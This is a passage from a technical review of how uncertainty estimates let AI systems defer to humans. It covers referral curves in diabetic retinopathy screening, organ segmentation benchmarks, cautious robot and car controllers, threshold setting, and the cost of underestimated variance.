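Van der Vaart and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the Gaussian prior. They trained agents in 18 environments and found that the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian. A Laplace prior, which makes large weights more likely, raised scores at T = 1 without further tuning. A prior learned from trained networks in other environments raised them further and nearly closed the gap between T = 1 and T = 0 in three of the four games. Neither prior made much difference at T = 0.

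Their evidence on the likelihood is harder to interpret. Q-learning agents usually assume that their errors, the differences between predictions and targets, are normally distributed, and statistical tests rejected this assumption in every environment. When van der Vaart and colleagues instead used a distribution learned from a trained agent's errors, agents with T = 1 outscored those with T = 0 in three games. But both versions scored much worse than agents with only the learned prior, and in the fourth game the agent learned nothing. A sharply peaked likelihood is probably hard to optimise, especially early in training, when errors are large.

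Inaccurate sampling might also contribute. The chosen sampler works well in supervised learning, but here it has to follow a posterior that changes as the agent collects data. Slowly converging methods failed to do this in the bandit problems.

A bandit agent does not have to assume a particular shape for the reward noise. Urteaga and Wiggins, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Thompson Sampling for Multi-Armed Bandits*, model each action's rewards as a mixture of Gaussians and let the number of Gaussians grow with the data. They report lower and less variable regret than nine methods from the *Showdown* when the reward distribution has several peaks or produces outliers. Their model describes the noise better, but it lacks the flexibility of a neural network because it assumes that average rewards depend linearly on the context.

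## Referring uncertain medical cases to a doctor

Medical referral is the simplest form of deference, and researchers usually judge it with a referral curve. They sort the test patients by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain share, measure the system's performance on the remaining patients, and repeat this for every share from 0 to 100 percent.

Suppose a system diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 100 of them wrong, and doctors have time to see 20 percent:

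| | Errors among the 200 referred | Errors among the 800 kept | Accuracy on those kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random referral | 20 | 80 | 90 |
| A score that catches 60 errors | 60 | 40 | 95 |
| A perfect score | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Random referral leaves accuracy at 90 percent on average, however many patients the doctors see, so its curve is flat. A useful score makes the curve rise. If accuracy goes from a to b when the system refers a share r of patients, the share of errors it has caught is

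1 − (1 − r)(1 − b)/(1 − a)

In the second row, this is 1 − 0.8 × 0.05/0.1, or 60 percent. Random referral would catch 20 percent.

### Dropout uncertainty on retinal photographs

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, tested this kind of referral on diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't detected in time. They used photographs from a public competition, 35,126 for training and 53,576 for testing, which clinicians had graded from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). They trained one network to detect any disease and another to detect at least moderate disease. They ran each photograph through each network 100 times, with a new random dropout mask each time, and used the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities as the uncertainty.

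For any disease, referring 20 percent of the photographs raised accuracy from about 87 percent to at least 90 percent, which means that the score caught roughly 40 percent of the errors. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a diseased eye gets a higher predicted probability of disease than a healthy one. Messidor is a separate collection of 1,200 photographs that Leibig and colleagues didn't use for training:

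| | None referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition photographs, any disease | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Competition photographs, at least moderate | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor, any disease | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor, at least moderate | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

Britain's National Health Service requires screening to detect 85 percent of diseased eyes and clear 80 percent of healthy ones. The networks met this standard after referring 0 to 20 percent of cases, depending on the task and the network. The 100 passes took less than 0.2 seconds per photograph, negligible compared with a doctor's time.

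Leibig and colleagues also turned dropout off and ranked the photographs by the entropy of the single output. When the task was to detect any disease, referring up to about 30 percent of the photographs this way was worse than referring them at random. But the plain output of a different network, built by one of the competition's entrants, worked as an uncertainty score. So sampling clearly helped Leibig and colleagues' networks, but it may be unnecessary when a network's plain output is already a good score.

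### Patients from another country

A hospital may use a system on patients and cameras that differ from those in its training data. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), Filos, Farquhar and colleagues trained networks on the competition photographs, which came from the United States, and tested them on photographs from India. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), Band, Rudner and colleagues repeated the comparison with more methods and with networks about ten times as large. Both groups looked for disease that was at least moderate and ranked patients by the entropy of the averaged prediction.

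On American photographs, an ensemble of dropout networks did best in both studies. But the larger networks left little room for improvement. When Band and colleagues referred half the patients, the referrals caught 82 percent of a plain network's errors and 86 percent of a single dropout network's errors.

The two studies disagree about the Indian photographs. The table gives accuracy with no referral and with half the patients referred, and the share of errors caught, calculated with the formula above:

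| | Filos: accuracy (%) | Filos: errors caught (%) | Band: accuracy (%) | Band: errors caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.5 → 77.5 | 52 | 86.2 → 87.6 | 55 |
| Dropout | 78.6 → 84.1 | 63 | 86.8 → 88.1 | 55 |
| Mean-field | 77.2 → 81.1 | 59 | 84.1 → 92.1 | 75 |
| Deep ensemble | 78.8 → 84.3 | 63 | 87.5 → 92.4 | 70 |
| Dropout ensemble | 79.4 → 87.1 | 69 | 87.6 → 88.0 | 52 |
| Mean-field ensemble | not tested | | 87.0 → 93.7 | 76 |

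Random referral would catch 50 percent. The dropout ensemble ranked first in the earlier study, but in the later one the mean-field ensemble ranked first and the dropout ensemble was barely better than chance. The studies used different networks, image processing and tuning, and Band and colleagues used 5 passes per dropout network while Filos and colleagues used 100. Nobody has determined which of these differences reversed the ranking.

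Referring more patients sometimes lowered accuracy on the rest. When Band and colleagues raised the share of patients referred from 50 to 70 percent, the deep ensemble's accuracy on the remaining Indian patients fell from 92.4 to 90.1 percent. The plain network's accuracy fell to 85.4 percent, slightly below its level with no referral.

AUC fell much further. For dropout, it fell from 94.0 percent with no referral to 87.4 percent with half the cases referred and 65.3 percent with 70 percent referred. For the plain network, it fell from 92.2 to 80.1 and then 55.4 percent. With half the cases referred, AUC had fallen for nine of the twelve methods, and Band and colleagues conclude that for most methods, referring cases by uncertainty was no better than referring them at random. That seems too harsh, because accuracy rose for all twelve.

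Accuracy and AUC can diverge because a few confident mistakes have a large effect on AUC. If a system classifies 90 healthy eyes and 10 diseased ones without referring them, and gives 5 of the diseased eyes the same low probability as the healthy ones, its accuracy is 95 percent but its AUC is only 0.75. The falling AUC is still a serious warning, because a doctor never sees the cases the system gets confidently wrong.

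A fixed threshold could fail in a way that a referral curve doesn't show. Band and colleagues' dropout network was less accurate on Indian photographs than on American ones (86.8 against 90.9 percent), yet when an Indian photograph was paired with an American one, the Indian one had the higher uncertainty only 37.6 percent of the time. A hospital that set its threshold on American patients would therefore probably refer a smaller share of Indian patients, even though the network makes more mistakes on them. AUC without referral, the usual check, wouldn't show the problem either, because it was higher on the Indian photographs.

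A few hundred labelled photographs from the new country can help. Band and colleagues used 733 Indian photographs, together with American ones, to choose settings such as the learning rate and dropout rate. They didn't train on the Indian photographs, but accuracy on Indian patients improved, and it rose more steeply as the system referred the first half of them to a doctor.

### Disease more severe than in training

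Band and colleagues also trained networks only on eyes with moderate disease or less, and tested them on 3,524 photographs of more severe disease. Every one of these eyes is diseased, so accuracy is the share of severe cases that the system recognises. The last column gives the chance that a severe case has higher uncertainty than a photograph of the familiar kind:

| | Accuracy, none referred (%) | Accuracy, half referred (%) | Severe case ranked as more uncertain (%) |
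|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 86.4 | 99.5 | 34.9 |
| Dropout ensemble | 87.4 | 99.4 | 38.3 |
| Plain network | 74.4 | 93.2 | 44.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5 | 89.8 | 56.8 |
| Mean-field ensemble | 73.5 | 87.4 | 60.4 |
| Radial ensemble | 54.4 | 58.0 | 79.7 |

The radial ensemble is a mean-field method that draws its random weights differently. Dropout did best here, and the deep ensemble was no better than a plain network.

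Ranking these methods by how well they detect unfamiliar photographs would exactly reverse their order. Severe disease mostly shows stronger versions of the signs of moderate disease, so a network that has learned those signs can classify severe cases confidently and correctly. The radial ensemble was uncertain about severe cases largely because it couldn't recognise them.

The accuracies after referral are probably optimistic for a real clinic, because they assume that the system refers half of the severe cases. If the dropout network instead referred the half of all patients it was least certain about, it would probably refer fewer than half of the severe cases, because it was more certain about those than about the others. More dangerously, the plain and mean-field networks gave low uncertainty to many of the severe cases they missed, so those patients would go home without a doctor looking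 at their scans.

### Whether the doctor is right

A referral curve measures performance only on the patients the system keeps. Reading it as the benefit to all patients assumes that the doctor diagnoses every referred patient correctly. In the example with 1,000 patients, a perfect doctor would reduce the total number of errors from 100 to 40. A doctor who is wrong about 10 percent of the 200 referred patients would add 20 errors, for a total of 60.

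The doctor may struggle with the same cases as the system. If the doctor is wrong about half of the 60 patients the system got wrong, and about 5 percent of the other 140, the doctor makes 37 errors. Referral then reduces the number of errors by 23, not 60, leaving 77 in total.

The doctor's own mistakes also limit how many patients the system should refer. If the system would get 10 of the next 200 patients wrong and the doctor would get 20 wrong, referring them would add 10 errors, even if the doctor had time to spare. With a perfect doctor, referring more patients could never add errors, so the only limit would be the doctor's time.

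Some tests build the perfect expert into the score. Adams and Elhabian (2023), in *Benchmarking Scalable Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Organ Segmentation*, had networks outline organs in three-dimensional scans. They then replaced the most uncertain parts of each outline with the correct answer, a little at a time, and measured the area under the curve of the remaining error. For the pancreas, they trained on scans with smaller tumours and kept the 50 with the largest tumours, relative to the pancreas, as a shifted test. Lower scores are better:

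| | Spleen | Pancreas, smaller tumours | Pancreas, largest tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 2.54 | 8.66 | 8.95 |
| Dropout | 1.31 | 8.90 | 9.45 |
| Concrete Dropout | 0.28 | 4.29 | 7.54 |
| SWAG | 0.74 | 9.34 | 9.89 |
| Ensemble of four | 0.71 | 4.70 | 5.65 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.57 | 5.46 | 6.01 |

Learning the dropout rate worked best on familiar scans, and the ensemble worked best on the largest tumours. The scores varied a lot between patients, and the spleen dataset has only 41 scans, so small differences mean little. The scores also combine the quality of the outlines with the quality of the uncertainty estimates. A real radiologist would make some mistakes when correcting the outlines, and these could change the ranking if one method mostly referred parts that are also hard for people.

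The labels in the retinal studies raise a similar problem because they are medical experts' judgements. Band and colleagues acknowledge that some are wrong, and Leibig and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10 percent of the competition photographs are too poor to grade by British standards. Some of the confident errors that remain after referral may therefore be the grader's mistakes.

### Ambiguous images

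A rising referral curve doesn't show that a score measures epistemic uncertainty. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 photographs are so blurred that both labels are equally likely, and the system gets the other 800 right. It makes about 100 errors, all on blurred photographs. A score that only measures blur would refer those 200 and bring accuracy on the rest to 100 percent. But more training wouldn't improve the system's predictions, and a doctor looking at the same photographs would also get about 100 wrong. Regret, a stricter test, would therefore be zero for every patient.

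Referring blurred photographs can still be worthwhile if the doctor takes a new photograph or examines the eye. In that case, the referral curve is evidence that the system is useful, but not that its uncertainty estimates reflect the limits of its training.

Leibig and colleagues' results suggest that ambiguity accounts for much of their uncertainty score. The most uncertain photographs came mainly from the grades on either side of the line between healthy and diseased. Patients whose two eyes had different diagnoses were also overrepresented. At one threshold, their photographs made up nearly 20 percent of those referred and about 8 percent of those kept. Photographs of everyday objects had higher uncertainty on average than retinal ones, but the scores overlapped heavily, which Leibig and colleagues attribute to the many uncertain diagnoses among the retinal photographs. A separate detector,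 trained to reconstruct the network's features, distinguished the everyday photographs much more clearly.

The best evidence that the networks' uncertainty reflects more than ambiguous photographs comes from Filos and colleagues, who tested the same trained networks with dropout on and off. With half the American patients referred, accuracy was 91.3 percent with dropout on and 86.1 percent with it off. The difference may have arisen because disagreement between dropout masks revealed gaps in the network's knowledge. But averaging over masks may also have given better estimates of how ambiguous each photograph was, and the entropy score doesn't separate these two effects.

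Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, criticise both the assumption that the expert is perfect and the credit given for detecting ambiguous cases. In their tests, a robot policy refers cases to a stronger but imperfect policy, and they count only the improvement that the stronger policy achieves. A medical version would have doctors diagnose the referred patients without seeing the existing labels, then check both the doctors and the system against a more thorough examination. Cases that are equally ambiguous for the doctors and the system would then add nothing to the measured improvement on average.

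The retinal and organ studies all used archived images, and this section covers no prospective trials, including any from 2025 or 2026. Studies of archived images can't test whether doctors judge a scan differently when they know a system's prediction was uncertain, or whether they have time for all the patients it refers.

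## Cautious control and asking for help in robots and learned policies

A car keeps moving after it asks for help, so a warning is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to act. A controller's decisions also affect its later inputs. A small steering error can take a car to a position that its training data never included, where it is likely to make a larger one. The car has to decide whether to ask for help at each moment, usually by comparing an uncertainty score with a threshold set in advance. It can't sort a whole day's situations by uncertainty and hand over the top 10 percent, as a referral curve assumes.

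### Slowing down when unsure

A robot that learns to avoid obstacles by trial and error has to hit some of them first. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, wanted it to hit them slowly. Their network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and outputs a logit f for the chance of a collision. To get a spread of values for f, they train several networks on random resamples of the data and apply dropout to each. The cautious collision probability is

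P = sigmoid(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f)

where λ sets how cautious the robot is. For each sequence it could follow, the robot adds up

task cost + P × c × speed²

where c is the weight given to collisions. It makes the first movement of the cheapest sequence, then plans again.

The standard deviation enters before the sigmoid because disagreement between logits barely shows in probabilities close to 0 or 1.

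For an example of the effect on speed, let the task cost be the squared gap between the robot's speed and a target of 1.2 metres per second, with c = 10 and λ = 1. If P doesn't depend on speed, the best speed is 1.2/(1 + 10P):

| | Mean of f | Standard deviation of f | P | Best speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor | −3 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Unfamiliar corridor | −3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
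| Unfamiliar corridor, spread ten times too small | −3 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.74 |

In the last row, the robot drives almost four times as fast as it should, and faster than in the familiar corridor.

Kahn and colleagues first trained a simulated drone to fly at 0.5 metres per second past a single obstacle, using 50 networks and a dropout rate of 0.2. With λ at zero, the drone came close to its target speed but crashed at high speed while learning. Raising λ made the crashes slower, though a very high value kept the drone below its target speed.

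Any extra penalty might make a drone safer just by slowing it down everywhere. The paper tests this by replacing the standard deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety, and 100 improved it only by making the drone much worse at its task. This is the best evidence in the paper that the standard deviation contained information about the drone's surroundings.

The results on real robots are weaker. To plan in real time, these robots used only five networks and a dropout rate of 0.05. A real drone had substantially fewer collisions with λ at 2 than at zero, but it didn't reach its target speed. A radio-controlled car had 13 percent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second with λ at 1, and both versions eventually avoided collisions in almost 70 percent of attempts. Each version had only two runs, so the 13 percent reduction could be due to chance.

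Kahn and colleagues suggest that the real drone stayed slow either because its uncertainty was too high or because the method doesn't seek out better strategies. A robot that avoids a place collects no data there, so its caution can perpetuate itself, just as a bandit agent's neglect of an action can.

### Warning a driver in time

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) measured how early uncertainty rises before a crash. They trained a dropout network to steer a simulated car from camera images by choosing one of 200 angles. Mutual information was the best of the scores they tried. A desktop computer ran 128 dropout passes per frame at about six frames per second.

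In the five crashes they list, mutual information first crossed its threshold 3.5 to 7.5 seconds before impact and peaked 1.2 to 5.2 seconds before impact. Only the crossing can serve as a warning, because nobody can tell that a score has peaked until it falls. The car drove at about 15 miles per hour, so it covered about 20 metres in three seconds.

The experiment is decent evidence that uncertainty rises before crashes, but an alarm based on it would go off falsely so often that a driver would soon ignore it. The threshold for predicting a crash three seconds ahead caught 73 percent of crashes, but uncertainty also exceeded it in 28 percent of the moments that didn't lead to a crash. At six frames per second, that is about 100 false alarms per minute of safe driving, although many would come in clusters.

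In a later study, *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019), Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues let the car act on its uncertainty. They kept the early layers of the network fixed and tried dropout, mean-field inference and HMC on the later ones. Their main score is decision confidence, the share of sampled networks whose steering angle is within a set distance of the chosen angle. If half the samples steer left round a parked car and half steer right, the average angle points straight at it. Decision confidence is then at most about half, whether the car chooses the left, right or average angle.

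The car slows down and alerts the driver if decision confidence falls below 0.7. If it falls below 0.6, the car brakes and asks the driver to take over. The car also slows down if confidence is above 0.7 but mutual information exceeds 0.45. In unfamiliar conditions, these rules raised the mean-field network's share of collision-free runs from 0 to 90 percent. On the road where it had trained, the car had no collisions and never asked the driver to take over.

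The 90 percent includes runs in which the car stopped for the driver, since safety here means avoiding a collision. Michelmore and colleagues also set their thresholds after seeing how uncertainty changed as the car approached an obstacle in earlier runs, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of hazards.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

The guarantees in the title come from a Chernoff bound. To estimate a probability to within θ, with at most a chance γ of missing by more, it is enough to take

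n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

independent samples. With θ and γ both at 0.05, that is 738 samples.

Researchers can use the bound to estimate how often a controller keeps the car safe, treating each simulated run as a sample. The guarantee then holds only for the simulated conditions. Michelmore and colleagues trained networks to take the first exit from a roundabout at noon in clear weather, then tested them in other weather. Before they included rain, the dropout network was safe in 87 percent of runs. With rain, it was safe in 58 percent, plus or minus 5 points. Running more simulations in dry weather would have made the first estimate more precise without revealing this drop in safety.

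The mean-field network was safe in 91 percent of runs and the HMC network in 77 percent, although HMC converges to the exact posterior. Michelmore and colleagues blame HMC's wide variance for taking the car outside the safety boundaries. These runs tested steering alone, without the rules for slowing and stopping, so the wide variance could not make the car safer.

The bound's other use is to measure decision confidence, where the samples are networks drawn from the approximate posterior. Suppose the exact posterior's steering angles follow a bell curve whose standard deviation equals the allowed distance. About 68 percent of the angles are then close enough to the chosen one, and the car gives a warning. If the approximation has a third of that standard deviation, the figure is 99.7 percent and the car gives no warning. Drawing more networks makes the estimate of 99.7 percent more precise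 but does not correct it toward 68 percent.

The bound is also hard to use in real time. With 128 samples per frame, it guarantees decision confidence only to within 0.12, which is more than the gap between the thresholds for slowing and stopping.

### Consulting a language model

Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, replace the human driver with a language model. They test this on FrozenLake, a grid where an agent gets a reward of 1 if it reaches a goal without falling into a hole and 0 otherwise. A policy trained by reinforcement learning normally chooses the moves. At each step, the system runs the policy 100 times with a dropout rate of 0.2 to estimate its uncertainty. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the language model picks the move instead, using a prompt that describes the nearby squares and includes the policy's suggestion.

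On new maps of the same size as the training maps, no language model raised the average reward by more than 0.01. The gains came when a policy trained on 8 by 8 maps had to walk on smaller ones. These are its average rewards with helpers of different sizes, in billions of weights:

| Map | Policy alone | 14 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
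| 5 by 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6 by 6 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 7 by 7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

These rewards don't show that uncertainty is a good guide to when to ask for help, because the system consulted its helper at every step in all of these tests, and always asking would have produced the same results. Monteiro and colleagues argue that the combination matters because language models alone did badly, but they tested the models alone on maps of the original sizes. Testing a language model alone on the small maps would have been a more useful comparison.

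Always asking is sensible when the policy alone almost never reaches the goal, and the system asked less often on familiar map sizes (at most 59 percent of steps). But with five of the seven helpers, the system never asked on the 7 by 7 maps set aside for tuning and asked at every step on the 7 by 7 test maps. The gate's fixed threshold shouldn't produce opposite behaviour on two similar sets of maps.

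The score is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty because it adds mutual information to the average entropy of the samples, which gives total uncertainty. An even split between two equally good moves scores 0.69 nats even when the dropout passes agree. The average tuned threshold for the largest helper was 0.48, so the system would ask for help even though either move would do.

### Unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar situations

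Keller and colleagues offer a cheaper score for robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They leave the trained policy as it is and record the features it computes for its training demonstrations. For a new situation, the score is the variance of a Gaussian process on these features, which needs no labels. With a single demonstration, it is

1 − k²/(1 + λ)

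where λ is now a small constant and the kernel k falls from 1 towards 0 as the situation's features move away from the demonstration's. If λ is 0.001, the score is 0.001 at the demonstration itself, 0.75 where the kernel has fallen to 0.5, and close to 1 far away. Like a Bayesian last layer, the method can't notice an unfamiliar situation that produces familiar features.

They tested it on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks, against the disagreement between two separately trained policies. One version of the score uses features from the part of the network that processes images and language, and the other uses features from the part that produces actions. Referral means handing a situation to a stronger policy before the robot starts, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one:

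| | Correlation with task failure | Referral across all tasks | Referral within tasks | Minutes to score 500 situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-policy ensemble | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 38.8 |
| Kernel variance, image and language features | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Kernel variance, action features | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 8.9 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0 | |

The kernel scores were about as good as the ensemble and do not require training a second policy. The faster one took about a fiftieth of the time. When Keller and colleagues used the scores to choose which demonstrations to request, the final success rate was 65.7 percent with the faster kernel score, 61.9 percent with the ensemble and 54.7 percent with random requests. Part of the advantage over the ensemble may come from never requesting the same demonstration twice.

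In the last row of the table, counting a task's demonstrations did at least as well as any uncertainty score across tasks, so a method can do well on the benchmark mostly by noticing which tasks lack demonstrations. Noticing this is still useful for a robot in a new home, where nobody has a count. But no uncertainty score helped much in choosing between situations within a task, partly because the same starting situation often led to success on one attempt and failure on another.

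To create clearer differences, Keller and colleagues changed the starting situations, for instance by rewording the instruction or blacking out the camera on the robot's wrist. Referral within tasks then scored 0.46 with action features and 0.40 with the other two methods. The stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of change, which favours referral. With the wrist camera blacked out, the stronger policy succeeded half the time and the original policy never did. Slight noise in the images raised some of the unfamiliarity scores without making the robot fail more often, so an agent that asked about everything unfamiliar would sometimes waste its helper's time.

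The scores also rose when something changed while the robot was moving. Keller and colleagues didn't test whether the scores rise early enough to prevent a failure, or how many false alarms each attempt would produce.

### Setting the threshold

A designer should choose an uncertainty threshold from the agent's own runs. Michelmore and colleagues prefer such runs to a recorded test set because each image a controller receives depends on its earlier decisions, and another driver's recording may contain situations that this controller would rarely reach.

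It is better to count false alarms per trip than per frame. If 1 percent of safe frames exceed the threshold, a 20-second trip at six frames per second has a 70 percent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming frames are independent. Neighbouring frames are usually similar, so the true chance is probably lower, but it can still be far above 1 percent.

A simple way to set the threshold is to record the uncertainty scores on safe, familiar runs and choose the level that only the top 1 percent of scores exceed. The scores only have to rank situations correctly, because the threshold scales with them. Retraining the policy changes the scores and makes the threshold out of date.

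The right threshold also depends on the helper. If a failure carries a penalty of 100 and a request for help a penalty of 2, an agent whose helper halves the chance of failure should ask whenever that chance is above 4 percent. If the helper reduces it by only a tenth, the agent should wait until it is above 20 percent. The thresholds Monteiro and colleagues tuned roughly fit this rule, averaging 0.48 for the largest helper and 1.08 for the unreliable one with 14 billion weights. To apply the rule directly, a designer would have to convert uncertainty into a probability of failure, which takes more than an uncertainty measure that ranks cases well.

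### What an underestimated variance costs

Ataei and Dhiman (2024), in *DADEE*, study a controller that needs the size of its uncertainty to be right. It uses a function that is positive in safe states, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a minimum clearance, and limits how fast each command may reduce it. If C is the room left before that limit, the controller accepts a command only if

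mean of C − margin − z × standard deviation of C ≥ 0

where z is 2.33 for a 99 percent chance of staying within the limit. With no extra margin and a bell-shaped C, a command that only just passes has exactly that chance. If the reported standard deviation is half the true one, the chance is 88 percent, and if it is a tenth, 59 percent. An overestimate has a cost too, since the robot may refuse to enter narrow spaces, but Ataei and Dhiman consider that the better mistake.

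If every standard deviation is too small by the same factor, a larger z corrects the error, as a larger λ does for Kahn and colleagues' robot. But the designer has to discover the factor first, possibly from collisions. Deferring by rank doesn't need this correction, because a shared factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

The error often varies with the input. In a small regression test by Ataei and Dhiman, dropout's calibration error was 0.29 within the range of the training data and 0.51 outside it, while the Laplace approximation's was 0.39 within and 0.26 outside. A single correction factor is unlikely to fix such errors. If the variance is too small mainly in unfamiliar states, as dropout's can be in a gap in the data, a pessimistic controller won't slow down there, and ranking states by variance to decide when to ask for help fails too.
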